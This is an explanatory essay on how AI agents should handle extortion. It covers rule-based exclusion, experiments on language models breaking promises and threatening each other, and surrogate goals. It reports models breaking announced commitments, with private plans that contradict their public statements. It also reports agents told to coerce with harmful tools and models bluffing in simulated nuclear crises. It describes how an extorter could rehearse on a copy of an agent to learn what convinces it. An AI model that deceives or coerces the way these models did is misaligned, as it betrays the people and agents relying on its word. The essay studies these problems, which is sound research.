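The agent could protect itself by believing larger claims less, but its belief must fall as fast as the claims grow. To keep refusing, it must give a claim of 10,000 a probability below about 10%, a claim of 100,000 below 1%, and a claim of a million below 0.1%. An extorter can keep the agent's belief up with evidence, such as a stolen file, and he can rehearse on his own copy of the agent to learn what convinces it. If the agent's belief stays at 20%, he can find the smallest claim that works, to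 within one unit, in about 14 trials by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 10,000. Gauthier had a similar worry when he refused to let a threat-ignorer make exceptions for disastrous threats.

A larger penalty for paying extortionists only raises the threatened loss at which the agent would pay. An infinite penalty would leave the agent unable to choose between its options, because almost everything it does has some tiny chance of leading to a forbidden payment, and any chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. Excluding forbidden options avoids this, as long as the developer specifies how likely an act must be to break the rule before the agent excludes it.

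The excluded option takes away the extorter's lever, but the owner bears the full loss when the threat is real. If the extorter can do 10,000 of damage and does it, the company loses 10,000 when it could have paid 10. Whether the policy is still worth having in advance depends on how many large claims are true:

| Share of such claims that are true | Expected loss from refusing one | Excluding payment is better if q is above |
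|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 |

If the agent's estimate of 20% is accurate, almost no real agent would be recognisable enough to justify exclusion. The case for exclusion is much stronger if extorters exaggerate and the agent cannot tell. This is likely for an AI agent, since much of what it knows about a threat comes from the extorter's messages. An agent that could check such claims as well as an experienced investigator would need the rule less.

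A developer who rules out payment has compared the policies herself, as an updateless target would, and given the agent only the result. The agent then has no estimate of q or e for an extorter to manipulate, but it also won't notice when the developer's estimates go out of date.

The designer also has to decide what to forbid. A rule against giving in to threats requires the agent to recognise a threat, and people disagree about what counts as one. A rule against a specific act, such as sending customers' medical records to a stranger, is easier to apply. But it forbids the act even in the rare cases where the act would be right, and the extorter can still demand something else.

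Anthropic uses this kind of exclusion in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. The exclusion covers a few acts, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic asks Claude to treat these limits as the boundary of what it will consider and not to weigh them against other reasons. It explains that the stakes are so high, or genuine exceptions so rare, that reliability is worth some wrong answers in unusual cases. It wants Claude to stay firm even against an argument that seems compelling, including one Claude thought of itself. The limits apply to Claude's own acts and do not require it to prevent the same acts by others, so it can always satisfy them all by refusing. An extorter therefore gains nothing by threatening to do something worse himself. Paying a ransom is not among these acts, so Anthropic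 leaves it to Claude's judgment.

### Do AI agents keep their promises?

Most experiments on AI agents and commitment concern promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, in six one-round games. They told the model what it had publicly promised and what the two to four other players had promised, and the model then chose its real action in private.

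In one of the games, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool. The organisers multiply the pool by 1.5 and share it equally among the players. If three players all promise five tokens and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. If one of them breaks the promise and contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each.

Across all the games, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. The rate ranged from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, it broke the promise 72.9% of the time on average. When gaining meant hurting the group, the rate was 38.4%, so most models took the effect on the others into account.

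These figures overstate how unreliable the models' own commitments would be. Shi and colleagues assigned the promises, so no model had chosen to make one, and they instructed each model to maximize its payout. In a single round with no reputation to protect, a model that follows this instruction has to break its promise whenever doing so pays. The models seldom kept a promise when it conflicted with the instruction.

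The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and score how aware each model seemed to be of breaking its word. For most models, the reasoning behind most of these choices showed little or no such awareness. If the reasoning reflects how they chose, these models usually worked out the best move as though they had made no commitment, rather than considering the commitment and rejecting it. An agent could fail to refuse an extorter in the same way, by treating the demand as an ordinary bill and weighing it against the consequences of not paying.

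In a later experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly promised an action of its own choosing, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, but broke 61.9% in a game where someone has to accept a small loss to spare the group a large one. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the effort game and 96.7% in a game where five diners split a restaurant bill. In the games where models broke their word most, their private plans already described a different action from the one announced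 in more than 90% of cases. However, a plan that a model writes when asked may not show how it decides, so this is limited evidence of deliberate deceit.

The restaurant game also shows why a broken announcement need not hurt anyone. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each gets 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. A lone diner who orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. Groups of Llama agents broke their word 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They did better than the GPT-5.2 groups, which ordered the expensive dish.

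Llama did badly in mixed groups because it often went along with what others announced. A single Llama agent grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 a round, while they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements.

An extorter who reads an AI agent's statement that it never pays is in a similar position to Llama, and it would be unwise for him to put q, the probability that the agent will refuse, near 1 because of that statement alone. Experience may help. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale. They were no more cooperative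 than before, but they had become predictable, and deterrence requires only that a refuser be predictable.

### Commitments that exist only in the prompt

Agents might find it easier to keep their word if something bound them to it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this within a set of 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario is a two-player game with two choices, such as rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the main test, 15 models, each playing against itself, reached the outcome with the best total result 61% of the time.

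The researchers then added a paragraph describing one of five arrangements and reran six of the models. The share of best outcomes started at 62%. A binding contract raised it by only 3 percentage points, while a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised it by 31.

In games of Chicken, contracts raised the share of games in which both players drove straight and crashed from 6% to 38%. A model that reads that the other player will swerve has a reason to drive straight, and if both models read this, they crash. Sending non-binding messages beforehand also raised the crash rate, to 26%.

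Real binding contracts could not have caused these crashes, because a driver who has to swerve cannot crash. The contracts were only text in the prompt, and the models were free to break them. So the experiment tests how models respond to being told of a commitment, which is also how an agent would usually learn of an extorter's commitment. It does not test whether binding devices work. The crashes also come from promises to give way, whereas an agent that refuses extortion commits to holding firm. Models may respond quite differently to an opponent who says he can't swerve.

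How the stakes are stated may also affect agents that weigh each case afresh. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numbers for each outcome to the stories, models chose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and the best joint outcome 10.6 points less often. The numbers made the stakes plainer but did not change them. An extorter who presents his demand as a list of losses might likewise get an agent to start weighing those losses.

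### How AI agents make and answer threats

There is less evidence about threats. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of AI agents arrange a meeting for their users. They told one agent to get its preferred time by coercion and gave it tools that could cause harm. It got that time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when told to negotiate fairly. But up to 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting, mostly when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The threatening agent's average result improved in nine of the 18 model pairings and got worse in seven.

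Threats worked against some models and backfired against others, so an extorter would want to know which model it was dealing with. The agents in this experiment could not use that knowledge, because the researchers had told them to threaten. In the study's other settings, agents that refused a request after a threat usually named the coercion and said it had not affected their decision. When told to make threats, some models did so in nearly every run, while Anthropic's Claude models almost never did.

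In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. When both sides' threats were highly credible, conflict accelerated.

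This apparently strong tendency to refuse is a poor guide to how an agent would respond to an extorter, because the models were playing leaders in a contest that one of them would win, and backing down in that role may look like losing. They also answered threats with attacks of their own, whereas the target in the ransom case only refuses.

Technology that lets an AI agent prove it will refuse extortion might also let extorters prove they will carry out their threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments could help AI agents cooperate but also makes extortion easier, because it allows credible threats. Targets have some protection when carrying out a threat would leave the extorter worse off, since the extorter may not follow through. An AI agent that always carried out its threats, and could prove it, would remove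 that protection. In the ransom case, it would raise the break-even q to 0.9. It could also bring in extorters who make no threats now because nobody would believe them.

Whether targets or extorters gain more depends partly on who can check the other's commitment first, as in a commitment race. A target might want its own agent to be easy to inspect and extorters' agents to stay opaque, but a technique that can prove an agent will refuse extortion could probably also prove that an extorter's agent will carry out its threats.

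### The experiment that is missing

In none of these experiments could an extorter learn a target's policy and then decide whether to threaten it. Nobody chose a partner in the promise games, and the threatening agent in the scheduling talks was instructed to make threats. The experiments therefore measure how agents act once a situation arises, but not whether refusing makes the situation arise less often, which is the effect that might make refusing worthwhile. An agent that refused every threat in such a test could serve its owner very well or very badly, depending on the value of q, which the test does not include.

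A better test would let several extorting agents choose among targets, some that pay and some that refuse, or leave them all alone. Extorters would lose something by carrying out a threat, and the experimenters would vary how much the extorters could learn about the targets beforehand. They would then count each target's losses over many encounters. If the extorters behave as the ransom case assumes, refusers should lose less than payers once extorters recognise them often enough. If extorters threaten known refusers anyway, the refusers will keep losing more than payers.

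Future models might behave differently from current ones even in that test. The rates above vary so much between models and games that none reliably predicts how a new model would behave in a new setting.

### Surrogate goals

Some researchers accept that AI agents will face threats and try to make those threats less harmful. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that extorters will threaten that goal instead of what the owner cares about. It is a simple kind of safe Pareto improvement.

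In the ransom case, suppose carrying out the threat costs the extorter 5. The owner makes the agent care as much about the extorter burning 5 of his own money as it does about the harm of 100. The extorter can then say "pay me 10 or I'll burn 5", and the agent will be as likely to pay as it was under the original threat. If the agent refuses and the extorter burns the money, he loses 5 and the owner loses nothing.

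A surrogate goal doesn't help an owner whose agent always pays, since the owner still loses 10 every time. It helps when the agent refuses. With q at 0.5, an owner whose agent refuses in the ransom case loses 25 on average, but with a surrogate goal the owner would lose nothing if every extorter switched to the new threat. Unlike a policy of refusing everyone, a surrogate goal doesn't make the extorter worse off, and the owner doesn't have to estimate q before adopting one.

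An extorter has no strong reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal if the agent gives in to both kinds of threat equally often. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, suggest that the owner could make the agent a little less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But an extorter who had never heard of the surrogate goal would keep making ordinary threats, and the agent would refuse more of them than its owner wanted.

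They tested whether language models can adopt such a goal at all, using four methods:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. The researchers train the model further on examples, so that it answers a threat to burn money as it would have answered the ordinary threat.
3. The model works in three separate conversations. In one it decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. In another it rewrites that threat as the ordinary threat it replaces. In the last it answers the rewritten message, with no sign that anyone changed it.
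4. The model follows the same three steps, but has extra training in rewriting threats.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the money that the rumours would have cost. For each scenario, they compared how often the model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. Extra training on examples gave the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and the plain prompt did much worse.

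An agent that cared about burning money in general might waste effort on preventing it, so the experiments also tested for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1–5% in these scenarios, and training on examples changed them by about 9%. Overall, the three-step method did best.

These results show that surrogate goals are feasible in simple cases, but they are weak evidence of how agents handle extortion. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Claude 3, all now more than two years old. In early trials some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to adopt, so the researchers wrote prompts that made them give in some of the time. Other models gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, about as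 often as to real ones, until the researchers prompted them not to. The rates at which the models gave in therefore partly reflect the prompts. The experiment also had no extorter who could choose between the two threats, so it could not show whether threats would shift to the harmless target.

A surrogate goal also has the same problem it is meant to reduce. Caring whether a stranger burns his own money helps the agent in advance, because an extorter can then threaten that instead of real harm. Once he makes the threat, though, paying him 10 costs the owner 10 and protects nobody. An agent that recalculates will refuse, and an extorter who foresees this will go back to threatening real harm. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the scheme works only if the extorter trusts that the agent really cares, and they worry that a model may be less likely to give in when a threat is clearly harmless.

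The three-step method deals with the second difficulty by keeping the model ignorant. The model that answers in the last conversation believes the threat is an ordinary one, so it has no reason to treat it differently. But the owner could remove the first two steps at any time, and an extorter who cannot see the agent's setup could not tell.
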